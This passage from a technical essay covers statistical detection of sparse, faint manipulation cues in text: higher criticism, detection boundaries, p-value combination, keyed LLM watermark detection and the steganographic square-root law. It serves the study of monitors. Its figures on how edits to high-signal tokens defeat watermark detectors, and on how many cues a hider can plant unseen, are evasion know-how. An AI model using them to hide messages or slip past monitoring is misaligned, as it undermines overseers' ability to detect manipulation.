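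Donoho and Jin therefore calculate Tukey's score at every cut-off and keep the highest value. The monitor first converts each unit's score into a p-value and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le p_{(2)}\le\dots\le p_{(n)}$. Each one then serves as a cut-off in turn. Exactly $i$ of the $n$ p-values are at or below $p_{(i)}$, whereas chance would put a share of about $p_{(i)}$ there, so

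$$\mathrm{HC}=\max_{1\le i\le n/2}\ \frac{\sqrt n\,\left(\tfrac{i}{n}-p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1-p_{(i)}\right)}}.$$

Here is the calculation for an invented text with 20 units. The table lists the eight smallest p-values, and the other twelve are spread evenly between 0.29 and 0.98.

| Rank $i$ | p-value | Number expected by chance | Tukey's score at this cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
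| 2 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

The higher criticism statistic for this text is 4.1, reached at the seventh-smallest p-value. No unit is suspicious alone, since the smallest p-value is 0.02 and a monitor making 20 separate checks would flag only values of 0.0025 or less. But seven p-values are at or below 0.09, when fewer than two would be expected by chance. Only about 0.13% of innocent texts would have that many.

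The real false positive rate is higher than 0.13%, because the test tries many cut-offs and keeps the largest result. Donoho and Jin therefore set the threshold by simulating innocent data. With 1,000 scores and a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is 4.77. Much of that comes from the smallest p-value, which can produce a large statistic on its own. An innocent text with 1,000 units has a 4% chance of containing a p-value below 0.00004, which is enough to raise the statistic to about 4.8. Donoho and Jin often recommend ignoring cut-offs below $1/n$, which lowers the threshold to 3.17.

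Higher criticism needs no estimate of $\beta$ or $r$ because the cut-offs it tries include the most informative one, wherever that lies. Trying many cut-offs raises the highest value found in innocent texts, but that value grows only like $\sqrt{2\log\log n}$, which is 2.0 for a thousand units and 2.3 for a million. Above the boundary, the excess from the cues grows much faster, like a power of $n$. Donoho and Jin proved that, in the limit of long texts, higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary, as does a likelihood-ratio test that is given the exact values of $\beta$ and $r$.

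Several better-known methods don't reach the boundary for all $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1. A test that uses only the most extreme score reaches it when $\beta$ is at least 3/4, but needs stronger cues when $\beta$ is lower. The same holds for the usual procedure for controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of innocent units among those flagged. R. A. Fisher's classical method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails throughout the range because the few cues change the total too little to be detected.

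Higher criticism needs no knowledge of the attack, but it does need a correct null distribution, and small errors in that distribution matter. In *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors*, Tian, Zhao and Sun (2025) estimated that gene-activity scores with no effect had a standard deviation of 1.33, when it should have been 1. If a monitor's scores were off by that much, an innocent text with 1,000 units would contain about 12 scores above 3 instead of the expected one or two, and the monitor would flag nearly every text.

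### What the boundary means for 1,000 units

The boundary describes what happens as a text grows without limit, and it leaves out slowly growing factors that still matter at realistic lengths. A monitor would therefore not usually catch a cue exactly on the boundary. The next table shows how often three simple tests detect 16 cues among 1,000 units, each with a false positive rate of about 5%. The first test adds up all the scores. The second flags the text if any single score is above 3.9. The third flags it if at least four scores are above 3.

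| Shift of each cue | Total of all scores | Any score above 3.9 | Four or more above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 (on the boundary) | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 41% | 55% |
| 2.5 | 35% | 76% | 90% |

On the boundary, all three tests miss at least 85% of the attacks. Reliable detection of 16 cues needs a shift of roughly 2.5 rather than 1.18. At that strength, counting the high scores clearly beats the other two methods, though by less than the theory might suggest. The counting test also has an unfair advantage, because its cut-off of 3 suits these particular cues. Higher criticism has to find the cut-off itself, so it would need about five or six scores above 3, while the counting test needs four.

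With only two cues, there is little to pool. When each cue's shift is at the boundary value of 2.54, the test for any score above 3.9 catches about 21% of attacks. Catching 80% requires a shift of about 4 per cue, which is too large for the cues to count as faint.

Donoho and Jin acknowledge that the texts or datasets required near the boundary "can become enormous". In their example, with $\beta = 1/2$ and $r = 0.05$, detection should in theory eventually succeed as the number of scores grows. With a million scores, the expected excess at the best cut-off is 1.6 standard deviations. With ten billion it is 2.3, still below the 2.5 that higher criticism typically reaches on innocent data of that size. The boundary is a good guide to which combinations of rarity and strength are hopeless and how the two trade off, but simulation at the actual text length is a better guide for a real monitor.

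### Detecting cues without finding them

In Donoho and Jin's simulation with a million scores, higher criticism distinguished data with 1,000 cues from data without them. But no cut-off would produce a useful list of the cues. A cut-off of 4.08 flags about 44 units, roughly half of them innocent, and misses 98% of the cues. A cut-off of 3 flags about 170 cues along with 1,350 innocent units. A monitor could therefore detect with near certainty that someone had tampered with a text without being able to locate most of the tampering.

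*Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) maps out where this happens. Most cues can be found only if $r$ is greater than $\beta$, which follows from the odds that a unit is a cue. Before the monitor looks at the unit's score, those odds are about $n^{-\beta}$, or 1 to 62 if there are 16 cues among 1,000 units. A score of $\tau$, typical for a cue, multiplies the odds by $e^{\tau^2/2}$, which is $n^{r}$. The odds therefore end up better than even only if $r$ exceeds $\beta$.

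Finding every cue without any mistakes is harder still, because the lowest-scoring cue has to rise above the highest-scoring innocent unit. This requires $r$ to be greater than $(1+\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$. For 1,000 units, the three conditions give these shifts:

| Cues in the text | To detect that there are cues | To find most of them | To find all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.18 | 2.88 | 6.07 |
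| 6 | 1.86 | 3.22 | 5.58 |
| 2 | 2.54 | 3.53 | 4.89 |

A monitor could in theory detect the manipulation but not locate most of it across the wide range of strengths between the first and second columns. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) calls this the "detectable" region, and notes that anywhere above the detection boundary, enough data makes it possible to estimate what fraction of the units are cues.

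The monitor may also be able to identify a few of the cues. In the simulation with a million scores, only about four would be above 4.8, and about three of those would be cues. Tian and colleagues analyse their method in terms of a "discovery boundary", above which a test can pick out some signals with few false ones among them. In the rare/weak model, this is possible once the highest scores in the text come mainly from cues, which requires $r$ to exceed $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$. When $\beta$ is above 3/4, this threshold is the same as the detection boundary, so a monitor that can detect these very rare cues can also identify at least one of them. When $\beta$ is lower, there is a narrow range of $r$ in which the monitor can detect that cues are present but cannot reliably identify any of them.

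A monitor could therefore show its operator some of the likely cues as well as raise an alarm. For example, the third test in the power table detects 16 cues with a shift of 2.5 in a text of 1,000 units 90% of the time. In such a text, about six units score above 3, and five of them are cues. The monitor could show the operator these six units and report that one is probably not a cue and that the text seems to contain more cues than the monitor can identify.

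Deleting the six phrases would remove less than a third of the manipulation. To catch 13 or 14 of the 16 cues, the operator would have to lower the cut-off to 1.5 and delete about 79 units, about 66 of them innocent. If the text is a product page or a news report, it might be easier to discard it and find another source. The six phrases are still useful as evidence, since a person who reads them together may see what they have in common.

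### Scores that aren't normal

Scores from real text may not follow a bell curve, and some cues may be stronger than others. In *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, Cai and Wu (2014) found the detection boundary for almost any distribution of innocent scores and almost any distribution of cue scores.

Their answer depends on how the likelihood ratio behaves at rare scores. Consider a score so extreme that an innocent unit exceeds it with probability $n^{-s}$, and write $n^{\gamma(s)}$ for how many times more probable that score is for a cue than for an innocent unit. If both tails of the distribution contain such a score, use the one with the larger ratio. Under some regularity conditions, the rarest cues that any test can detect have

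$$\beta^*=\frac12+\max\left\{0,\ \max_{s\ge0}\left[\gamma(s)-s+\frac{\min(s,1)}{2}\right]\right\}.$$

The formula expresses the same trade-off as the choice of cut-off. Moving to rarer scores (a larger $s$) leaves fewer cues to count, so it helps only if the likelihood ratio rises fast enough to make up for the loss. For normal scores, $\gamma(s)$ is $2\sqrt{rs}-r$, and the formula reproduces both branches of the original boundary. Cai and Wu also proved that when innocent scores are normal, higher criticism reaches the new boundary for a wide range of cue distributions, and using it doesn't require knowing which distribution applies.

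Two of their results apply directly to manipulated text. If the cues vary in strength, the strongest ones determine the boundary, so in a long enough text an attacker gains nothing by weakening most of the cues if a fixed share of them stays strong. The direction of the cues also doesn't affect the boundary when they are this rare. A text where half the cues raise scores and half lower them is as detectable, in the limit, as one where they all raise scores, as long as the monitor checks both tails. With more than about $\sqrt n$ cues, direction matters a great deal.

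Pooling helps more when innocent scores have heavier tails than the normal distribution, which seems likely for measures such as the surprise of each word. Heavy tails produce many extreme innocent scores, so a single extreme score is weak evidence of a cue. Donoho and Jin worked out the case of the double exponential distribution, which has much heavier tails. With 16 cues among 1,000 units, the boundary for higher criticism is a shift of about 1.0 standard deviation, compared with 2.9 for a test that uses only the most extreme score. For normal scores, the boundaries are 1.18 and 1.37.

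Units may also differ in how much they can reveal. If a monitor compares how often each word appears in a suspicious collection of texts and in a trusted one, a word that appears only twice can't show a small difference in frequency the way a common word can. Chan (2023), in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, proved that ordinary higher criticism falls short of the boundary in such cases, because the uninformative units dilute the rest. The remedy is to leave out words that appear fewer than some minimum number of times, calculate the statistic for several minimums, and take the highest value.

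### Cues too ordinary to be found when few

On the grinder page, innocent writers choose the favourable word half the time, so no score is rare. Even a manipulator who always chooses it at a slanted place makes it only twice as probable there, which keeps the likelihood ratio at each place from exceeding 2, however long the text is. Cai and Wu's formula then gives $\gamma(s) = 0$ and $\beta^* = 1/2$, so no test can reliably detect fewer than about $\sqrt n$ cues of this kind.

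With 1,000 places, 16 of them fully slanted, the count of favouring words rises by 8 on average, while chance alone moves it by about 16 in either direction. Even the best possible test flags manipulated texts only about 20 percentage points more often than innocent ones. Higher criticism can't improve on this, because there are no unusually small p-values to count. It helps only with cues that innocent writers seldom produce, such as a phrase more slanted than 99% of innocent phrases, and using "solid" in place of "heavy" isn't nearly that rare.

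Research on watermarks, the closest application of this theory to real text, supports the same conclusion. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a language model's choice of words that someone with a secret key can detect. When a person edits the text, some words keep the pattern and the rest become noise, so the result is a mixture like the one in the rare/weak model. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) develops a test similar to higher criticism that works without an estimate of how much of the watermark has survived.

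*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) gives detection boundaries for several types of watermark. They depend on how many words keep the pattern and on how uncertain each word was under the model, since a highly predictable word leaves little room for a watermark. If that uncertainty stays the same as the text gets longer, every type can be detected only when roughly $\sqrt n$ of the text's $n$ words keep the watermark, or about 100 in a text of 10,000 words. The key also tells a watermark detector exactly how the scores behave when there is no signal, which a monitor looking for manipulation doesn't know.

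## What changes when the cues are everywhere, or the monitor knows their direction?

Detecting a slant that runs through a whole page is a different problem from detecting six strong phrases hidden in a long document. The amount of text a monitor needs to detect such a slant depends mostly on whether the monitor's builder knows which way each cue pushes.

### Two thresholds

Suppose again that a monitor has $n$ independent scores, each standard normal in innocent text, but a slant now shifts every score by a small amount $\tau$.

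A directed test adds the scores up in the direction of the push, as the plain count did on the grinder page, where $\tau$ was 0.2. The excess, in standard deviations, is

$$\frac{n\tau}{\sqrt n}=\tau\sqrt n ,$$

which becomes large once $\tau$ is well above $n^{-1/2}$.

Now suppose that the cues push some scores up and others down, and the builder can't tell which. Adding the scores is useless, because the shifts cancel. The usual omnibus test for this situation, the chi-square test, squares each score before adding. In innocent text a squared score has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, and a shift in either direction raises the mean by $\tau^2$. The excess is therefore

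$$\frac{n\tau^2}{\sqrt{2n}}=\tau^2\sqrt{n/2},$$

and $\tau$ has to be well above $n^{-1/4}$.

The difference is large for faint cues because the omnibus test's chi-square total depends on the squared shift, which is much smaller than the shift itself. With 1,000 scores and shifts of 0.1, the directed total is expected to be 3.16 standard deviations above its mean for unslanted text, and the chi-square total only 0.22. At a false positive rate of 5%, the directed test detects about 94% of slanted texts and the omnibus test about 8%. The omnibus test would need 200,000 scores to reach 3.16 standard deviations.

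A more sophisticated omnibus test would not help. If each cue's direction is an independent coin toss, the variance of the likelihood ratio over innocent texts is about $n\tau^4/2$ while it is small, so it approaches zero when $\tau$ is far below $n^{-1/4}$. In the example the variance is 0.05, so no test's power can exceed its false positive rate by more than about 11 percentage points.

### How much of the direction matters

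The builder needs to know which cues push the same way, but not whom the page favours. *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Sparse Binary Regression* (Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin, 2015) treats these two unknowns separately. In its one-sided problem, all the effects share a sign, which may be positive or negative, while in its two-sided problem each effect has its own sign.

A monitor loses little power if it knows that the cues all point in the same direction, but not which direction. It can calculate the total and flag the text if it is unusually high or low. In the example, power falls only from 94% to 89%.

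Rough guesses about individual cues also help a lot. If the builder guesses the direction correctly at a fraction $a$ of the places, the directed excess is multiplied by $2a-1$. If 75% of the guesses are right, the excess is halved, and four times as much text would compensate. With shifts of 0.1, the directed test beats the chi-square test once more than 53.5% of the guesses are right, although neither test is useful at that level.

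Detection is harder on the grinder page than in the model with normal scores, because each place offers only two words. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that when every observation is a yes or a no and there is only one observation per effect, no test for two-sided effects works, however strong the effects are. Suppose innocent writers choose evenly between two words and the slanted writer prefers one, but the builder has no idea which. Averaged over the two possibilities, each word still has a probability of one half. A builder who can't tell that "solid" is kinder than "heavy" therefore has no evidence, even if the slanted writer picks the kinder word every time.

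Most readers can tell which way the wording of a product page slants it, so a monitor for slanted pages would start with a good idea of the cues' directions. It would know much less about the lists of animals that changed models' answers in Boix-Adsera and Tessler's experiments, because readers can't tell from a word like "badger" whether it makes a model more likely to claim consciousness.

### Which test suits which attack

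A text may also have cues in an intermediate share of its phrases, such as a tenth. If $S$ of the $n$ scores are shifted, the two formulas become $S\tau/\sqrt n$ for the directed total and $S\tau^2/\sqrt{2n}$ for the chi-square test. The table gives the shift per cue at which each test reaches 3.16 standard deviations with 1,000 scores.

| Slanted units among 1,000 | Directed total | Chi-square test |
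|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 250 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 32 | 3.13 | 2.10 |

Knowing the cues' direction helps a monitor most when the cues are everywhere. When the cues are so few that each must shift its score by more than about 1.4, squaring the scores before adding them works better than plain adding, because squaring gives extra weight to high scores.

*Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) works out which omnibus test is best at each level of rarity. It studies how to test whether an outcome depends on any of $p$ possible causes, such as whether a trait depends on any of several hundred thousand genetic variants. In the simplest version, each cause has a normally distributed score and the effects can have either sign.

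When more than about $\sqrt p$ causes have an effect, the chi-square test is essentially optimal. When fewer do, as with rare cues that all push one way, higher criticism is best, and the largest score alone does as well when very few causes have an effect.

Using the wrong test can greatly reduce sensitivity. To detect a single shifted score among a million, the chi-square test needs a shift of around $p^{1/4}$, or 32 standard deviations, while the largest-score test needs only about $\sqrt{2\log p}$, or 5.3. Since a monitor won't know how many cues an attacker used, it could follow Arias-Castro and colleagues' suggestion and run both the chi-square test and higher criticism, with a stricter threshold for each. This covers every level of rarity, but it doesn't recover the sensitivity lost by not knowing the cues' directions.

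### Fisher's method and its relatives

A monitor's evidence may also come as a handful of p-values instead of a thousand similar scores. It might run ten independent checks on a document, one for loaded adjectives, another for the order in which products appear, and so on. The best-known way to combine the results is Fisher's method, which dates from 1932 and adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

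$$T=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i .$$

In innocent text, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each term has a mean of 2 and $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. The monitor can use this distribution to calculate a single combined p-value.

Fisher's method has a rival that first converts each p-value into a normal score, then adds the scores and divides by $\sqrt n$. It carries the name of the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, whose team described it in what *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) calls an obscure footnote to a study of soldiers. A third option uses only the smallest p-value. The three can disagree badly about the same ten checks:

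| Results of the ten checks | Fisher | Stouffer | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.2 | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.89 |
| One at 0.00001, nine at 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.089 | 0.0001 |

*Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) shows that each common method is a likelihood-ratio test, and so the best possible test, for a particular kind of departure. Stouffer's method is best when the scores are normally distributed and all shifted by the same amount, as in the model of a text slanted throughout. Fisher's method gives more weight to very small p-values.

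Fisher's method still does well on dense cues if each p-value tests for a shift in the cue's direction. With 1,000 scores and shifts of 0.1, its total is about 2.9 standard deviations above its expected value without manipulation, compared with 3.16 for the plain sum. If the p-values are two-sided, the method becomes an omnibus test and loses most of its power.

Theory also supports Fisher's method as a default. Fang, Chang and Tseng (2022), in *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals*, recount a 1973 proof that Fisher's method is asymptotically optimal for a fixed number of tests as the data behind each test grows. But they add that it can perform poorly in practice if only some of the checks carry a signal, for example two out of ten. A manipulator who slants only the adjectives would produce that pattern.

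If the checks share a direction that the monitor doesn't know, the monitor can run Fisher's method once for each direction and keep the stronger result, an idea that goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson. At worst this doubles the combined p-value, and *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited* (2009) finds that doubling is very accurate when the p-value is small.

### Watermarks: faint cues with a key

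Watermarks are the best evidence that this works on real text. They are faint cues that a language model's developer plants, and a program with the secret key can detect them from a few hundred words of text.

The simplest design is close to the grinder page. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that uses the key to pick a random set of "green" tokens before each word, then slightly favours them. A detector with the key counts the green tokens, just as a monitor could count the words that favour Bellwood.

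The Gumbel-max watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, leaves less of a trace. At each step, the key and the last few tokens together generate a random-looking number $U_w$ between 0 and 1 for every possible next token $w$. If the model gives token $w$ the probability $P_w$, it writes the token with the highest value of

$$U_w^{1/P_w}.$$

Suppose the model gives "solid" a probability of 0.6 and "sturdy" 0.4, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. The model writes "sturdy" because its value, $0.7^{1/0.4}=0.41$, is higher than the value for "solid", $0.5^{1/0.6}=0.32$. If the numbers are truly random, the model chooses "solid" exactly 60% of the time, so the watermark doesn't make any word more common on average.

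A detector with the key regenerates the numbers and looks up the number $Y$ that belonged to each token in the text. A human writer has no access to the numbers, so in human text $Y$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In watermarked text $Y$ tends to be high, because a high number made its token more likely to be chosen. Aaronson's detector gives each token a score of $-\log(1-Y)$ and adds the scores. Since $1-Y$ is the token's p-value, this is Fisher's method, apart from the factor of 2.

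In human text, each token's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, the mean rises to 1.5, so after a hundred such choices the expected total is 50 points, or 5 standard deviations, above the human average. When the model assigns 99% probability to one token and 1% to the other, the mean rises only to 1.048, and it takes about 10,700 tokens to reach 5 standard deviations.

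A detector needs much less text if it knows which tokens were free choices. Suppose that one token in 20 is an even choice between two words and the rest are forced. Adding up the scores of all tokens takes a text of 40,000 tokens to reach 5 standard deviations, while adding up only the scores of the free choices takes a text of 2,000 tokens. Lattimore (2026) points out in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* that a detector doesn't need the original model to find the free choices, since even a crude substitute could pick out most of the forced tokens.

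### When adding up is not the best test

Every token carries the watermark, but a small share of tokens provides most of the evidence, so a sum isn't necessarily the ideal test. When the model is 99% sure of a token, it usually writes that token whatever the random numbers are, so the score reveals almost nothing. About once in a hundred such tokens, it writes an unlikely word instead, which requires a very high random number for that word, typically around 0.99.

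*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* calculates how much this limits detection when people have also edited the text. In a text of $n$ tokens, the share that still carry the watermark is about $n^{-p}$, so a larger $p$ means heavier editing (this $p$ is not a p-value). The model's total probability for all tokens except the most likely one is about $n^{-q}$, so a larger $q$ means a more predictable text. In the limit of long texts, detection is possible if $q+2p<1$ and impossible if $q+2p>1$. Tests that add up a fixed score for each token succeed only if $q+p<\tfrac12$.

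The next table applies the two boundaries to a text of 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors. It gives the smallest probability the model can leave for other tokens if the watermark is to remain detectable.

| Tokens still watermarked | Best possible test | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100% ($p=0$) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10% ($p=0.25$) | 1% | 10% |
| 2.5% ($p=0.4$) | 16% | 40% |

The paper's own test, the relative of higher criticism, reaches the better boundary.

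At realistic lengths the advantage is smaller. For the model that gives one option 99% probability at every token, a test that counts p-values below 0.01 needs about 6,200 tokens to reach 5 standard deviations, compared with 10,700 for the sum. Lattimore designed a score that gives more weight to extreme values and proved that, when every choice is equally predictable, the number of tokens needed grows roughly as $1/H$ instead of $1/H^2$, where $H$ is the average uncertainty per token. His brief trials confirmed the gain on artificial data, but the new score did slightly worse than Aaronson's on real language.

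Even with a key, editing does a lot of damage. The researchers behind *Robust Detection* generated texts of 400 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, and tested existing sum-based detectors at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Edit | Power |
|---|---|
| None | 87.8% |
| Random 5% of tokens replaced with synonyms | 64.7% |
| The 5% of tokens with the strongest signal replaced | 30.2% |

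Replacing five per cent of 400 tokens changes only 20 of them. The loss is so large partly because each token's random number depends on the tokens before it, so one replacement spoils several scores. With a window of five tokens, 20 replacements can spoil 100 scores or more. The last row shows the worst case, where the editor has the key and knows which tokens matter most. It also fits the idea that much of the evidence is in a few tokens.

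The model in this test also ran at a low "temperature", which makes it choose likely tokens more often and leaves little room for a watermark. At a higher temperature, nearly all the detectors missed only 1% of unedited texts after about 50 tokens.

### Omnibus tests on three watermarks

*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares sums with eight omnibus goodness-of-fit tests, which measure how far the whole distribution of scores departs from its expected shape. It covers three open models and three watermarks: Gumbel-max, inverse transform and Google's SynthID. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that two kinds of test missed at low temperature, with a false positive rate of 1%. The chi-squared test here sorts the scores into bins and compares the count in each bin with the expected count, so it differs from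 the sum of squares described earlier.

| Watermark and text length | Best sum-based test | Binned chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, 200 tokens | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Gumbel-max, 400 tokens | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| Inverse transform, 200 tokens | 38.7% | 21.8% |
| Inverse transform, 400 tokens | 27.1% | 3.6% |
| SynthID, 200 tokens | 58.8% | 36.4% |
| SynthID, 400 tokens | 44.4% | 10.4% |

But He and colleagues traced much of the omnibus tests' advantage over directed sums to repeated text rather than the watermark. Models repeat themselves at low temperature. A repeated phrase produces the same random numbers again, so identical scores pile up and distort the distribution. When the researchers removed the repeated scores, the omnibus tests did about as well as the sums.

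The omnibus tests had worked as intended, since they are designed to detect any departure from the expected distribution. But many departures are harmless, which is a problem for a monitor. A repetitive text without a watermark would presumably distort the scores in the same way. The human-written texts in the study produced false positive rates of only 0.4% to 1.5%, but boilerplate contracts might produce higher rates.

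Omnibus tests were most useful against an attack that sum-based tests mostly missed. He and colleagues simulated an editor who had the watermark key by replacing the half of the scores with the strongest signal with random values. For SynthID, the best sum-based test then missed 94.5% of the texts, while an omnibus test called Kuiper's missed 0.1%. Overwriting the high scores had brought the total back to a normal level, but the remaining low scores left the distribution with an odd shape. The ranking changed again under ordinary edits, so no single test was best in every case. When the researchers deleted 20% of the words from texts with the inverse-transform watermark, the best sum-based test missed 1.6% and the binned chi-squared test missed 14.5%.

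### A monitor without a key

Without the key, the same evidence can become undetectable. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) describes a watermark that no efficient program can distinguish from the model's normal output without the detection key, provided the text is unpredictable enough. However, *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) shows that many existing watermarks are detectable without the key. A text can be both normal and marked because a watermark can leave the distribution of texts unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, while clearly changing it for any one key (Han and Hashimoto, *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, 2026).

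Watermarking has made this a practical problem. Keverenge (2026), in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, reported that new Claude models launched from 2 August 2026 would mark their text worldwide. The mark lies in the choice of words, according to Gruber (2026) in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. On 11 August, Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, noted that the detection tools were still unpublished. Until a developer shares a detector, everyone else is like a monitor that suspects a slant but doesn't know its direction.

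A monitor for manipulation will seldom have anything as good as a key, because the manipulator has no reason to supply one. But it can list the possible directions of the slant. For example, a page that compares four grinders could favour or disparage any of them, so there are eight directions. The monitor can run a directed test for each direction and divide its allowed false positive rate among the tests. The next table shows how many scores it needs to catch 80% of slanted texts when each shift is 0.1 and the overall false positive rate is at most 5%.

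| What the monitor's builder knows | Scores needed |
|---|---|
| The direction | about 620 |
| That it is one of 8 | about 1,100 |
| That it is one of 1,000 | about 2,200 |
| Nothing about any cue's direction | about 124,000 |

A long list of candidate directions is therefore far better than none. Even with a thousand candidates, the monitor needs less than four times as much text as it would if it knew the direction, compared with 200 times as much if it has no list. The list has to exist before the monitor reads the page and has to include the true direction, so the monitor would miss a slant towards a company that nobody thought to include.

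The list replaces part of what a key provides, but not the exact null distribution. A monitor therefore has to estimate how innocent pages score, and when cues are dense, that estimate must be very accurate. If it is 0.1 standard deviations too low for every score, an innocent page looks exactly like a page with shifts of 0.1. The directed test with 1,000 scores would then flag 94% of innocent pages instead of 5%, and a longer text would raise that rate further.

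## How much can an attacker hide as texts grow longer?

A slant of constant strength becomes easier to detect as a text gets longer, but a longer text also gives an attacker more places to put cues, so the attacker can use a smaller share of those places. Researchers in steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary objects such as photographs, have worked out how these two effects balance.

Researchers who study hidden messages often start from a story by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons. Two prisoners may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will cut them off at any sign of a hidden message. Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, quotes the security researcher Ross Anderson, who argued in 1996 that a warden with more text can estimate its statistics better, so the prisoners can safely alter a smaller share of it. "The rate might even tend to zero", Anderson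 added. It does, because the amount that someone can hide at a fixed risk grows only with the square root of the space available. This rule is now known as the square-root law. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, dates the conjecture to 2005 and the first proof to 2006.

### Where the square root comes from

Consider a text with $n$ places where the writer has a choice of words. An innocent writer picks each word from a distribution $P$. An attacker does the same at most places, but at about $k$ of them, scattered at random, picks from a different distribution $Q$. The monitor knows $P$ and $Q$ but not which places the attacker chose, so any given place in an attacked text follows the mixture

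$$M=(1-\alpha)P+\alpha Q, \qquad \alpha=\frac{k}{n}.$$

Relative entropy measures how far this mixture is from innocent writing:

$$D(M\Vert P)=\sum_x M(x)\log\frac{M(x)}{P(x)} .$$

The KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio over attacked text, or roughly how much evidence of an attack one place in the text provides. It is zero when attacked and clean text have the same distribution, and its values add up across independent places.

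Let $d(x)=(Q(x)-P(x))/P(x)$ be the relative change that a cue makes to the probability of word $x$. Then $M(x)/P(x)$ equals $1+\alpha d(x)$, and for small $\alpha$

$$D(M\Vert P)\approx \alpha\sum_x P(x)\,d(x)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_x P(x)\,d(x)^2 .$$

The term in $\alpha$ vanishes, because a cue that makes some words more probable makes others less probable by the same total amount. The sum in the remaining term is the chi-square divergence,

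$$\chi^2=\sum_x\frac{(Q(x)-P(x))^2}{P(x)},$$

which measures how conspicuous a cue is. (It is a distance between distributions, not the chi-square test of the previous section.) Each place therefore contributes $\alpha^2\chi^2/2$, and the whole text contributes

$$n\cdot\frac{\alpha^2\chi^2}{2}=\frac{k^2\chi^2}{2n}.$$

*Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (Bloch, 2015) proves upper and lower bounds that approach this value as $\alpha$ shrinks. The evidence quadruples when the number of cues doubles and halves when the length of the text doubles, so an attacker who doubles the cues needs a text four times as long to keep the evidence constant.

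Pinsker's inequality turns the result into a limit on every possible test. A test's power can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance, which is no more than $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the relative entropy of the whole text.

On the grinder page, innocent writers choose evenly between two words. If a cue is a place where the attacker always picks the word that favours Bellwood, then $P$ is (0.5, 0.5), $Q$ is (1, 0) and $\chi^2$ is 1. With 20 such cues among 10,000 places, the relative entropy is $20^2/20{,}000=0.02$, and $\sqrt{0.02/2}$ is 0.1, so no test's power can exceed its false positive rate by more than 10 percentage points. The true maximum is about 8 points, because the cues add an average of ten words favouring Bellwood to a count whose standard deviation is 50.

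### When detection becomes certain

Pinsker's inequality shows only that a small number of cues is safe for the attacker. To show that a larger number is unsafe, Filler compares a plain count with a threshold halfway between the averages for innocent and altered objects. On the grinder page, $k$ cues raise the average by $k/2$ words, so the threshold is $k/4$ words from each average, or $k/(2\sqrt n)$ standard deviations. With 1,000 cues among 10,000 places, this distance is five standard deviations, so false alarms and misses each occur less than once in a million texts.

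Whether a monitor can detect manipulation in long texts therefore depends on how fast $k$ grows. If it grows faster than $\sqrt n$, both error rates shrink to zero. If it grows more slowly, every test gets close to guessing. If it grows at the same rate as $\sqrt n$, the risk of detection approaches a constant. The next table compares an attacker who keeps to the 10-point limit with one who always uses 0.4% of the places. The monitor uses the best test at a false positive rate of 5%.

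| Places in the text | Cues within the 10-point limit | Their share of the text | Power against them | Power against a constant 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 10 | 0.4% | 7% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 7% | 11% |
| 250,000 | 100 | 0.04% | 7% | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% | 7% | 99% |

These are very long texts. The grinder page had 100 places in 1,000 words, so a text with 10,000 places would be as long as a novel. On the grinder page, the 10-point limit allows two cues.

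A falling share isn't enough to protect the attacker. If $k$ grows as $n^{0.6}$, the share shrinks towards zero, but the relative entropy rises from 3.2 at 10,000 places to 7.9 at a million. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, criticise an earlier definition of security for this reason. It required only that the relative entropy per symbol tend to zero, which allows the total to grow until the warden is almost never wrong.

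### How conspicuous each cue is

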